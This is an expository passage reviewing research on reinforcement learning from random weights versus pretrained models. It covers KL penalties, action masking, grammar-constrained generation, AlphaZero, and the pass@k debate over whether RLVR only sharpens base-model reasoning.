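To test how the penalty for invalid outputs affects validity, researchers have to vary the penalty and keep everything else the same. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLEDLM* with a generator of molecules for OLEDs, the light-emitting components in many screens. They trained a network from random weights on 9 million molecules written as text, fine-tuned it to aim for requested properties, and then applied reward training with a fixed penalty for each invalid molecule. Before reward training, 82.9% of the molecules were valid.

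| KL coefficient | Valid | Unique, share of valid | Distinct valid molecules per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 84.2% | 83 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 88.9% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 93.8% | 91 |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 95.7% | 92 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Validity was highest without a KL penalty, probably because the penalty pulled the generator back towards a model that made more mistakes. But the penalty preserved variety, so the generator with the lowest validity produced the largest number of distinct valid molecules.

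The fixed penalty for invalid molecules had a much larger effect on validity. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered validity from 97.4% to 88.5%. These comparisons appear to be based on single runs. Uniqueness also depends on the number of samples. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, only 67.2% of the valid molecules were unique in the study's main test of 10,000 molecules.

*CADENA* (2026) found that dropping the KL penalty did not clearly harm a model that writes programs that build 3D mechanical parts. After each step of a program, the reward measured how closely the shape built so far overlapped with the target. A program that failed to run scored zero. On three test sets, the share of invalid results fell from 2.6%, 3.8% and 12.0% after imitation to 0.3%, 1.2% and 0.7% after reward training without the penalty. A version with the penalty did better on samples of 1,000 parts, but on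 the full test sets the differences were small and inconsistent. *CADENA* attributes the high validity to the score of zero for programs that don't build.

*CAD-Coder* (2025) reports the opposite outcome for a similar task. When the reward measured only geometric error, the model began to write invalid code after about 200 steps. Invalid code produced no shape to measure, so the reward gave no feedback on these failures and training stopped. Together, the three studies suggest that validity survives mainly when the reward explicitly scores invalid outputs below valid ones. The first chess runs show that such a reward is not sufficient, because a collapsed generator may have no valid outputs left for comparison.

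The pretrained model matters more for qualities that the reward doesn't measure. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) found that removing the KL penalty from reward training of an image generator clearly reduced image quality and variety. The generator reached the same reward with the penalty, but training took longer.

Limiting the size of each gradient can prevent a loss of fluency without a KL penalty. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write GPU code that began to produce repetitive nonsense during reward training. A small KL penalty made the reward level off, so the researchers tightly limited gradient size instead, which kept training stable.

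The style of outputs can drift even when they remain correct. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a small language model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had two correct versions, and most pairs differed in length, for example because one included an optional "that". People choose between such versions according to context. When the reward favoured brevity and there was no KL penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the two optional-"that" constructions it had practised. A KL coefficient of 0.04 made the shift more gradual. When the reward favoured neither version and there was no KL penalty, the share of short versions ended anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed.

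## When does reinforcement learning from random weights succeed?

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from random weights, without human games, and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. Its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess. Neither network had to discover the rules of its game by trial and error, because the surrounding program offered it only legal moves, so their success doesn't necessarily contradict the chess-puzzle ablation. Other successes from random weights have a similar explanation.

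### Go and chess from random play

The first versions of AlphaGo learned in much the same way as the main chess-puzzle generator. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), they began by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go that a programmer could write down, so a program had to learn from recorded games or from games it played itself.

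In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights using only self-play, without recorded human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as their self-play network to predict moves in a large collection of human games. It played better than the self-play network at the start and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network became the stronger player within 24 hours. The imitation network received no reward training afterwards, so this result compares imitation alone with self-play alone.

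The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting point. AlphaGo Master had the same network design, search method and reward training as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Their Elo ratings were 5,185 and 4,858, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 87%. But Master also relied on handcrafted features and quick simulated games from an older program, so the human games may not be the reason it was weaker. Still, the match shows that a Go program that started from random weights could become stronger than one that started from human games.

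#### A network that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero learned with the help of a search, rather than through the kind of policy gradient that failed in the chess-puzzle ablation. For each board position, its network outputs a probability for every move, $p$, and a prediction of the game's result, $v$. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then explores 1,600 possible continuations, favouring moves with a high probability under $p$, moves that have led to promising positions, and moves it has rarely explored. The number of times the search visits each move determines a second set of probabilities, $\pi$. In the first 30 moves of a game, for example, a move with 960 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of 60%.

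Training then reduces the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $z$ is the game's actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term has the same form as an imitation loss, with the search taking the place of a human player. The network therefore gets a target for every move it makes, as well as a result at the end.

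The search can find better moves than an untrained network because it applies the real rules. Whenever a simulated game reaches the end, the program scores it correctly, however poor the network's predictions are. The network probably learns to judge positions near the end first, and those judgements then improve the search in earlier positions. Search also matters after training, since the trained network's rating was 3,055 without it, about 2,100 points lower than with it.

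#### What the rules supply

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

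AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded chess moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so a move chosen uniformly at random would be legal 0.43% of the time. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.

Without this step, random play would look much like the output of the untrained puzzle generator. Suppose there are 30 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts 80 turns, counting both players. The chance that 80 uniform choices in a row are all legal is

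$$\left(\frac{30}{4672}\right)^{80} \approx 4 \times 10^{-176}$$

Every random game is legal because the illegal moves are removed. AlphaZero's network could therefore learn which legal moves are good without first having to learn legality, as the puzzle generator did.

Every game also ends in a result. In Go, the program scores the game after at most 722 moves, and one side always wins. In chess, AlphaZero counts very long games as draws, but even random players sometimes reach checkmate by chance. A puzzle generator has no such guarantee, because a legal chess position can easily have no interesting solution.

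Self-play also keeps the rewards varied. An untrained Go player would lose every game against a champion and always receive a reward of −1, which would provide as little signal for a policy gradient as a batch of illegal chess positions. When the player faces itself, one side earns +1 and the other −1. If both sides are equally likely to win, the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and each result carries one bit of information, the maximum for a reward with two values. The odds stay roughly equal as the player improves, because its opponent improves too.

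The puzzle generator had no opponent whose level matched its own, so it faced the full standard from the first step.

Even with these advantages, AlphaZero's chess run used 44 million games, and the project used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. Rules that guarantee valid moves make learning from random weights possible, but the learner may still need an enormous amount of experience.

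### What happens without a mask

Silver and colleagues used action masking throughout, so their results don't show how much it contributed. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested its effect by comparing masking with penalties for invalid actions.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks from random weights in a simplified strategy game, where a worker has to collect resources and carry them back to a base. Each collection and each delivery earns 1 point. To give an order, the network selects a square on the map, a type of action and several details such as a direction. Usually only two squares hold a unit that can take orders, so a random choice of square is less likely to be valid on a larger map. The chance falls from 12.5% on a 4 × 4 map to 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map.

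With masking, the program removed invalid attack targets and squares without a usable unit from the network's choices. In the other runs, the network could choose any square, and the penalty for each invalid action was 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point. The table gives the score at the end of training, averaged over four random seeds. The last column gives the scores of the networks that trained with a mask but played without one.

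| Map | Random choice finds a usable unit | Masking | Best of four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With masking, the networks earned their first point within about 400 of the 500,000 training steps on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the networks with penalties took between 8,000 and 17,000 steps to earn theirs. The networks with penalties therefore did find rewards, but too rarely to learn from them.

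The penalties did teach the networks to choose valid actions. On the three larger maps, the networks almost completely stopped selecting squares without a unit in eight of the nine combinations of map and non-zero penalty. But they still collected almost nothing, probably because they had learned to give harmless orders, such as telling a unit to do nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the largest penalty discouraged exploration.

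These networks had an easier task than the puzzle generator because each invalid action brought an immediate penalty, whereas the generator received a single score for all 77 tokens. Even so, a network that learns validity through penalties may learn to produce only outputs that are valid but useless, such as legal but dull chess positions.

#### Why a masked network doesn't learn the rules

A mask works on the network's raw scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Take four actions with equal scores, each with a probability of 25%. If the third is invalid, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the others rise to 33% each. Suppose the network then picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. These are the gradients for the four scores:

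| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that masking invalid actions gives a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. But the gradient for an invalid action's score is zero, so the network doesn't directly learn that the action is invalid. This explains why performance fell when they removed the mask. On the largest map, the network then selected squares without a unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. It still performed far better than the networks trained with penalties, probably because it had learned to give high scores to useful actions.

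The mask in this experiment was also incomplete. The network could still select a valid unit and give it an invalid command, such as harvesting in a direction with no resources. Masking can therefore leave some invalid outputs possible, as long as it makes valid ones common enough for the network to learn from the reward.

### Molecules that stay valid at every step

Another way to guarantee validity is to change how the learner builds its outputs. *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Kearnes and colleagues, 2018) introduced MolDQN, which edits a molecule directly instead of writing it as a text string. It starts with a known molecule or with nothing. At each step, it either adds an atom or adds, strengthens, weakens or removes a bond.

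Before each step MolDQN takes, a program lists the edits to the molecule that respect valence, the number of bonds each kind of atom can form. For example, if carbon and oxygen are available, there are four distinct ways to add an atom to cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, because the new atom can be either element and its bond can be single or double. MolDQN chooses only from this list, so every molecule it builds is valid, including the intermediate ones.

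This also allows a reward at every step, because a program can calculate the properties of a small valid molecule, while a half-written text string may not describe any molecule. MolDQN gives later steps more weight so that the final molecule counts most. With a limit of 40 steps, the reward at step 20 counts for $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its full value. Without pretraining, the network learns to estimate the total future reward of each possible edit, a method called Q-learning.

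The following results are for drug-likeness, a score between 0 and 1 that combines several simple chemical properties. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for the two pretrained methods, GCPN and ORGAN, from an earlier study.

| Method | How it builds molecules | Pretraining | Valid | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | Valid edits | None | 100% | 0.64 |
| Best next edit, with 10% random edits | Valid edits | None | 100% | 0.914 |
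| MolDQN | Valid edits | None | 100% | 0.948 |
| GCPN | Graph, step by step | Yes | 100% | 0.948 |
| ORGAN | Text string | Yes | 2.2% | 0.896 |

Even completely random edits always gave valid molecules, while only 2.2% of the molecules from ORGAN, a pretrained text generator, were valid. In this comparison, the method of construction affected validity far more than pretraining did. But text generators can do much better than ORGAN. Wen and colleagues' OLED generator also wrote text, and up to 98.8% of its molecules were valid after pretraining and reward training.

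The second row of the table shows how much the setup helped. A program that learned nothing and usually took the edit with the highest immediate score reached 0.914. Training MolDQN improved on this modestly. On another common test, which rewards molecules that dissolve in oil rather than water, adding carbon atoms wherever possible did almost as well as MolDQN. The resulting molecules looked nothing like drugs, and Zhou and colleagues call this measure "broken".

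The guarantee also covers only the rules that the program checks. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Design* (2023) points out that MolDQN's molecules are valid as flat diagrams of atoms and bonds, but some may have no possible shape in three dimensions because the edits ignore factors such as the angles between bonds. Zhou and colleagues added a few rules to make the molecules more realistic. They banned new bonds between atoms already in rings, to avoid strain, and allowed only rings of three to six atoms, the most common sizes. A pretrained generator would have to learn this chemical knowledge from examples.

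#### Chess puzzles by editing

Feng and colleagues' evolutionary search uses the same idea for chess. Each search starts from a position in a dataset, usually one that is not a puzzle. The program randomly adds or removes pieces, or plays a few random moves, and tries again if the result is illegal. It then scores the new positions for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness, keeps the best of the old and new ones, and repeats.

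Starting from a legal position helps because a small edit usually leaves most of the board's structure intact. Unlike a random string, the position already has its kings in place and a reasonable number of pieces, so the search can reject illegal edits without rejecting almost everything.

The puzzles resemble the original game positions when there are few edits and rounds, and become much stranger as both increase. Feng and colleagues see this as a way to find kinds of puzzles that a generator trained on existing ones might miss.

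This method's original positions come from existing games, so it does not start from nothing. It also has no network that improves with practice. Each search eventually discards its progress and starts again from a new position.

### Programs that cannot break the grammar

Programming languages have a grammar, which specifies how small expressions combine into larger ones and is a more general kind of structure than the fairly specific rules for chess positions and molecules. Zhou, Li and Póczos (2020), in *Unsupervised Program Synthesis for Images By Sampling Without Replacement*, built a grammar into a generator and trained the generator from random weights.

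The generator receives a picture and must write a program that draws it. Programs combine circles, squares and triangles using union, intersection and subtraction. For example, the program "square, circle, subtract" draws a square with a round hole if the circle lies inside the square. The reward depends on how closely the program's picture matches the target, so an imperfect program can still receive some reward.

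The generator keeps a list of the parts it still has to write, and a mask removes every token that doesn't fit the next part. When the grammar requires an operation, the mask reduces the options from 34 to three. The mask depends on the tokens already written, just as a checker for balanced brackets has to count the open ones.

Zhou, Li and Póczos tested the generator on pictures that need programs of three, four or five shapes. With the full method, the average similarity score on new pictures was between 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the grammar, the reward stayed near its minimum.

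They attribute this failure to the scarcity of valid programs, but that may be only part of the explanation. Without the grammar, the vocabulary has 27 shapes, three operations, and markers for the start and end. A string of $2n-1$ random tokens forms a valid program of $n$ shapes with probability

$$\frac{C_{n-1} \times 27^n \times 3^{n-1}}{32^{2n-1}}$$

where $C_{n-1}$ is the Catalan number that counts the ways to nest the operations. For three shapes this is about 1.1%, and for five shapes about 0.05%. The generator wrote 19 programs per picture, so at 1.1% about 18% of the pictures would get at least one valid program. This ignores the need to stop at the right length and assumes that an untrained network chooses tokens evenly. Still, valid programs were far less rare than legal chess positions.

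The reward probably made matters worse. The researchers raised all scores below 0.3 to 0.3 to avoid drawing conclusions from very poor pictures, so a valid program that produced the wrong picture could earn the same minimum score as an invalid one.

Besides the grammar, the generator needed an entropy bonus and a requirement to write 19 different programs for each picture, which kept it exploring. Without the bonus, the reward improved only for the shortest programs. When the generator could repeat programs, it soon got stuck on mediocre solutions. More variety helped here, unlike in the chess ablation, because different grammatical programs draw different pictures and can earn different rewards.

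#### When the pretrained model did worse

Pretraining seemed to be a disadvantage in one case from the same study. Zhou, Li and Póczos trained a network to imitate correct programs for a third of the pictures, then refined it with plain REINFORCE on all of them. The reward fell sharply for all three program lengths. They explain that the network had learned to write grammatical programs, but reward training destroyed this ability.

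The grammar mask would have prevented this kind of failure, so the refined network apparently did not have one. The comparison is therefore between a pretrained network that could produce invalid outputs and a network trained from random weights whose outputs were guaranteed to be valid. A pretrained network with the mask might have done better than either.

The collapse did not always happen. In a second experiment, the targets were pictures of furniture that the available shapes could only approximate. The table shows the average distance between the target and the drawing, where lower is better. For the second column, each network proposed five programs and only the best one was counted.

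| Training | One program | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 300,000 programs | 3.32 | 2.38 |
| Imitation, then reward | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| Reward from random weights, with the grammar | 1.51 | 1.47 |

Here reward training halved the pretrained network's error. Training collapsed only when the learning rate was too high (0.01 instead of 0.006) or when imitation training had stopped too early. The network that started from random weights trained successfully at the higher rate because a bad update could not make its programs ungrammatical.

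Part of reward training's advantage came from the data. Imitation used artificial pictures drawn by programs, which differed from real furniture, while reward training could use the furniture pictures directly. Imitation also penalises a program that draws the right picture if it differs from the program in the training example. On new artificial pictures with five shapes, the imitation-trained network scored 0.83 for similarity, compared with 0.99 on its training pictures.

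### A chess generator with illegal tokens masked

These examples suggest an experiment that Feng and colleagues do not report, which is to train the puzzle generator from random weights with a mask over illegal tokens. Imitation taught their generator both to produce legal positions and to make them resemble positions from real games, and this experiment would help to separate the two effects.

The mask has to depend on what the generator has already written, as well as exclude unsuitable symbols from each place. If it only excluded unsuitable symbols, uniform sampling would still put too many pieces on the board, and the chance of getting one king per side and at most 32 pieces would be about $10^{-20}$.

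| Rule | What the mask needs to know |
|---|---|
| Only pieces and blanks on squares | The current place in the string |
| No pawns on the first or last row | The current place in the string |
| One king per side, at most 16 pieces and 8 pawns each | The number of each piece so far |
| Kings not next to each other | Where the first king stands |
| Castling rights match the kings and rooks | The finished board |
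| The player who has just moved is not in check | Which attacks the remaining squares will open or block |
| The position can arise from the normal starting position | A possible history of the game |

A program can enforce the first five rules with simple bookkeeping, as long as it leaves room for any missing king. The rule about check is harder to enforce because pieces placed later can change whether a king is under attack. A rook on a later square can attack a king that was safe halfway through the board, and another piece can block an existing line of attack. A mask could handle this only by testing whether the partial board can still be completed legally.

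The last rule is harder still. Suppose White has all eight pawns, including those on b2 and d2, and a bishop on f4. Each symbol is acceptable on its own square, and the numbers of pieces are normal. But the bishop must have started on c1, and those two pawns have blocked its way out since the game began, so no legal sequence of moves leads to this position. Detecting such cases can require a complicated analysis of the moves that could have come before, so programs that check legality usually leave this rule out.

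Training could begin even if the mask didn't enforce every rule. With the first five rules enforced, an untrained generator would probably fill roughly the first five rows with pieces and leave the rest of the board nearly empty. Both kings would often be in check, which is illegal whoever moves next, but not always, so batches would contain both legal and illegal positions. The generator could then start to learn the remaining rule from the penalty of −2, as the generator of Selkee and colleagues did.

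It is harder to predict whether the generator would find puzzles. In ordinary games, 0.03% of positions met both criteria. At that rate, the 28 million positions of the main chess run would include about 8,400 puzzles, and at a hundredth of that rate, 84. In the experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, about 35 successful groups were enough for half of the runs to learn a rare skill, although their models were pretrained. So the experiment could work, but crowded random boards may contain far fewer puzzles than real games do, and every legal board would need a slow engine search.

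If the masked generator learned to make puzzles, legality would be the main thing the original generator lacked. If it wrote millions of legal boards without finding a puzzle, this would suggest that imitation also supplies arrangements of pieces from which puzzles are easier to reach. In both cases, the boards would probably look strange to chess players, because neither the mask nor the basic reward favours positions that arise in real games.

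## Does supervised pretraining also limit what the learner can reach?

A policy trained on reward learns only from the outputs it produces. Imitating human examples first makes useful outputs common and unusual ones rare, so the policy might never try a better approach that people have overlooked. The usual reason for taking this worry seriously is AlphaZero, which learned without imitating human games.

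In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to language models. They call supervised pretraining a "double-edged sword" because it helps a model find rewards but may also trap it near the solutions in its data. One reason they give is that most text records results without the reasoning behind them. A model that often reads "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer without learning the method that "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" would show it. They argue for using reward from the start to teach models to reason.

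### Go on a small board

AlphaGo and AlphaZero differed in several ways at once, so Han and colleagues ran a smaller comparison meant to isolate the effect of the starting point. On a 9 × 9 board, one network imitated 80,824 games by expert players and then improved through self-play, with a KL penalty for moving away from what it had learned. The other began self-play from random weights. The table gives the second network's results and the difference in Elo rating each implies.

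| Opponent of the network from random weights | Games won | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% | – |
| Imitation, then reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1 | 66% | 115 |
| Imitation, then reward with a KL coefficient of 0.5 | 92% | 424 |

The two reward-trained opponents had the same pretraining and differed only in penalty strength, so the penalty probably caused the difference between 66% and 92%. It could also explain why the network trained from random weights won at all.

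A short calculation shows how strongly such a penalty can hold a player back. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty changes the relative probability of two moves $a$ and $b$ by a factor that depends on the difference in their value $Q$:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(Q(a) - Q(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose that human players choose move $b$ 50% of the time and move $a$ only 1% of the time, although the expected result of $a$ is 0.2 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. With the same human games, the ideal policy chooses $a$ over $b$ only 3% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$, 13% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, and practically always when $\beta = 0.01$.

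Han and colleagues don't report two runs that would have separated the explanations: a pretrained network without a penalty, and a network from random weights with a penalty for departing from human moves. They expect that without the penalty and with unlimited training, both starting points could lead to the same best policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong KL penalty limits a Go player, but weak evidence that pretraining does.

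They included the penalty to follow common practice with language models, which can otherwise drift into gibberish that still earns reward. But recent reasoning projects often use a far weaker penalty or none. The coefficients are not directly comparable, because the rewards differ, but 0.1 and 0.5 are among the stricter values. The reference model can also change during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which results on programming problems suddenly got worse. The researchers made the current policy the new reference and reset the optimiser, and training could then continue. Since they made both changes together, it is unclear how much the old reference had been limiting the model.

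### Questions about vectors

For language, Han and colleagues tested the narrower claim that fine-tuning on bare answers harms later reward training. The model had to pick which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. Both versions they compared started from the same pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't compare pretraining with random weights.

| Training | Training questions | New questions |
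|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Reward only | 94% | 93% |
| SFT, then reward | 100% | 80% |

The model lost accuracy during SFT, before reward training began. It made 100 passes over 100 examples that gave the answer without any working, so it learned to answer immediately, and its accuracy on new questions fell to 82%. Reward training then used a KL coefficient of 0.5, which discouraged the model from returning to step-by-step working.

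With only 100 test questions, the gap between 93% and 80% is probably real, but the rise from 89% to 93% could easily be due to chance. The result fits the parity experiments, where imitation prepared a model to learn from reward because some of the examples showed the intermediate steps. The content of the examples seems to matter more than imitation itself.

### Starting from random weights in language

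Despite their paper's title, Han and colleagues consider reward training from random weights infeasible in natural language. Like Ranzato and colleagues, they reason that there are too many possible texts for random attempts to find a reward.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a curriculum that starts with artificial tasks, such as logic games, in a small vocabulary. Once a network has learned to reason there, training would gradually add tokens and harder tasks. To move to natural language, engineers would keep the network's middle layers and replace or retrain the layers that read and write tokens. As indirect support, they cite findings that training on program code helps language models, and that a transformer with random middle layers can learn to balance brackets when training adjusts only its token layers. They don't test the curriculum, and they acknowledge that badly chosen games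 could confine a model just as text might.

Besides a small vocabulary, the first tasks in such a curriculum would need short outputs, partial credit or a mask. The chess generator had a vocabulary of only 31 tokens, but it had to produce 77 tokens in a row before it could receive any reward.

### Does reward training only sharpen the base model?

A larger dispute is whether reward training can teach a pretrained language model to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reward training only makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve sometimes, an effect researchers call sharpening.

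Their main evidence is pass@k with a large number of attempts, $k$. They compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. These are their results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 821 new mathematics problems, in percent:

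| Steps of reward training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the whole run, the model's accuracy nearly tripled, while the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. These runs used no KL penalty, so the explanation for the Go result does not apply. Adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

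Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a different trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of these. A base model also gave high probabilities to solutions that its reward-trained version had written, although this check covered only two problems.

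Yue and colleagues give a similar explanation to Han and colleagues. Most outputs that depart from what the base model learned are nonsense and fail, so training pushes the policy back towards familiar solutions. But Yue and colleagues also think that pretraining makes learning possible, even though it limits what the model can learn, because there are so many possible texts that a model starting from random weights would find it nearly impossible to get a reward.

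Later results show a similar pattern. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found it in two smaller models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), published in November 2026, reports that reward training raised the pass@1 of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is small, and on a test of 30 problems it would amount to a single one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looks inside the models instead. It concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is reward training in which a program can check the answers.)

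In one of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. So imitating good examples can extend what a model can solve, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation itself limits the model.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@k for a large $k$ means that repeated sampling produces correct answers to many problems. Pass@k is therefore informative about later reward training, which relies on such samples. But it has several weaknesses as a test of what a model can do.

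Pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts, counts lucky guesses as successes. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. The base model scored 100% with 8,192 attempts per question, but guessing evenly among the 30 answers would be right at least once in 256 attempts 99.98% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

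Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On mathematics problems unlike those used in training, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 22.7% after GRPO training. At a threshold of four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. This measures how reliable each model is, but it can't establish whether the trained model's solutions are new, because sharpening also makes a model more reliable.

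Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing and removed the 12 AIME questions, out of 30, that seemed guessable. The pattern remained. Of the hardest remaining questions that each model had solved, they found valid reasoning for 5 of 6 from the base model and 4 of 6 from the trained one. The results were similar in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

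Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result by checking far more solutions. They counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a reward-trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed its base model for up to 1,024 attempts. The judging model could make mistakes, though the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts by hand.

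They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, and that the model currently reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.42. Attempts with correct reasoning score 0.48 above this on average and flawed ones 0.12 below, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument requires the model to reason correctly in some attempts already, so it is compatible with sharpening.

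Pass@k also can't prove that a solution is absent from the base model. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 1,024 attempts will all fail. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Even the chess generator with random weights had a chance of roughly $10^{-28}$ of writing a legal board on the lenient test. If reward training somehow raised that chance to 99%, nobody would say it had sharpened an existing skill. So, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, saying that a solution was "already in the base model" is meaningful only relative to a realistic number of attempts.

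### New gains hidden by losses

Pass@k is an average over many problems, so a model can learn to solve new problems and still score lower if it loses the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* when they used reward to train a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it gradually lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

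They blame these losses on how training divides effort among problems. With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about 1 in 8. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%, so more training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

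The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. As in Nie and colleagues' experiment, every failure scored −1 regardless of the other attempts, so the updates could still make failed answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests.

Their final method concentrates on unsolved problems but still uses some of the others. On three of four tests, pass@256 ended within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems). These results are better evidence that the method preserves abilities than that it adds many new ones. They also indicate that much of the narrowing comes from how researchers run reward training, not from pretraining. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since reward training raised pass@32 when they started it from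 early checkpoints without SFT.

Examples from a stronger model can add larger gains. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated between reward training and brief SFT on solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the current model solved very rarely or not at all. Averaged over five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Because this method combines imitation with reward, the result doesn't show that reward alone can achieve the same gain.

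### Watching a new method appear

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary language model's solution is new, because nobody can search everything the model learned from its training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a transformer from random weights on an artificial language whose rules they wrote.

Each rule links a symbol to a longer string. If a rule links b to "dff", the model can expand b into "dff" or contract "dff" back into b. In pretraining, the model imitated sequences of these single steps. In reward training, it had to contract a long string to one particular symbol in at most 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the right symbol and 0 otherwise. On the harder problems, writing out every step would exceed the token limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

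Reward training taught the model such shortcuts. Suppose one rule contracts "ae" to "c" and another contracts "bc" to "a". The model learned to contract "bae" directly to "a", combining the two steps. It also learned to make independent contractions at the same time. No single step in the pretraining data did either. The combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered ordinary ones after about 12,500.

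Before reward training, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. Afterwards it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on problems as hard as those in the two hardest groups. Training a pretrained Qwen model to simplify logical circuits gave a similar result.

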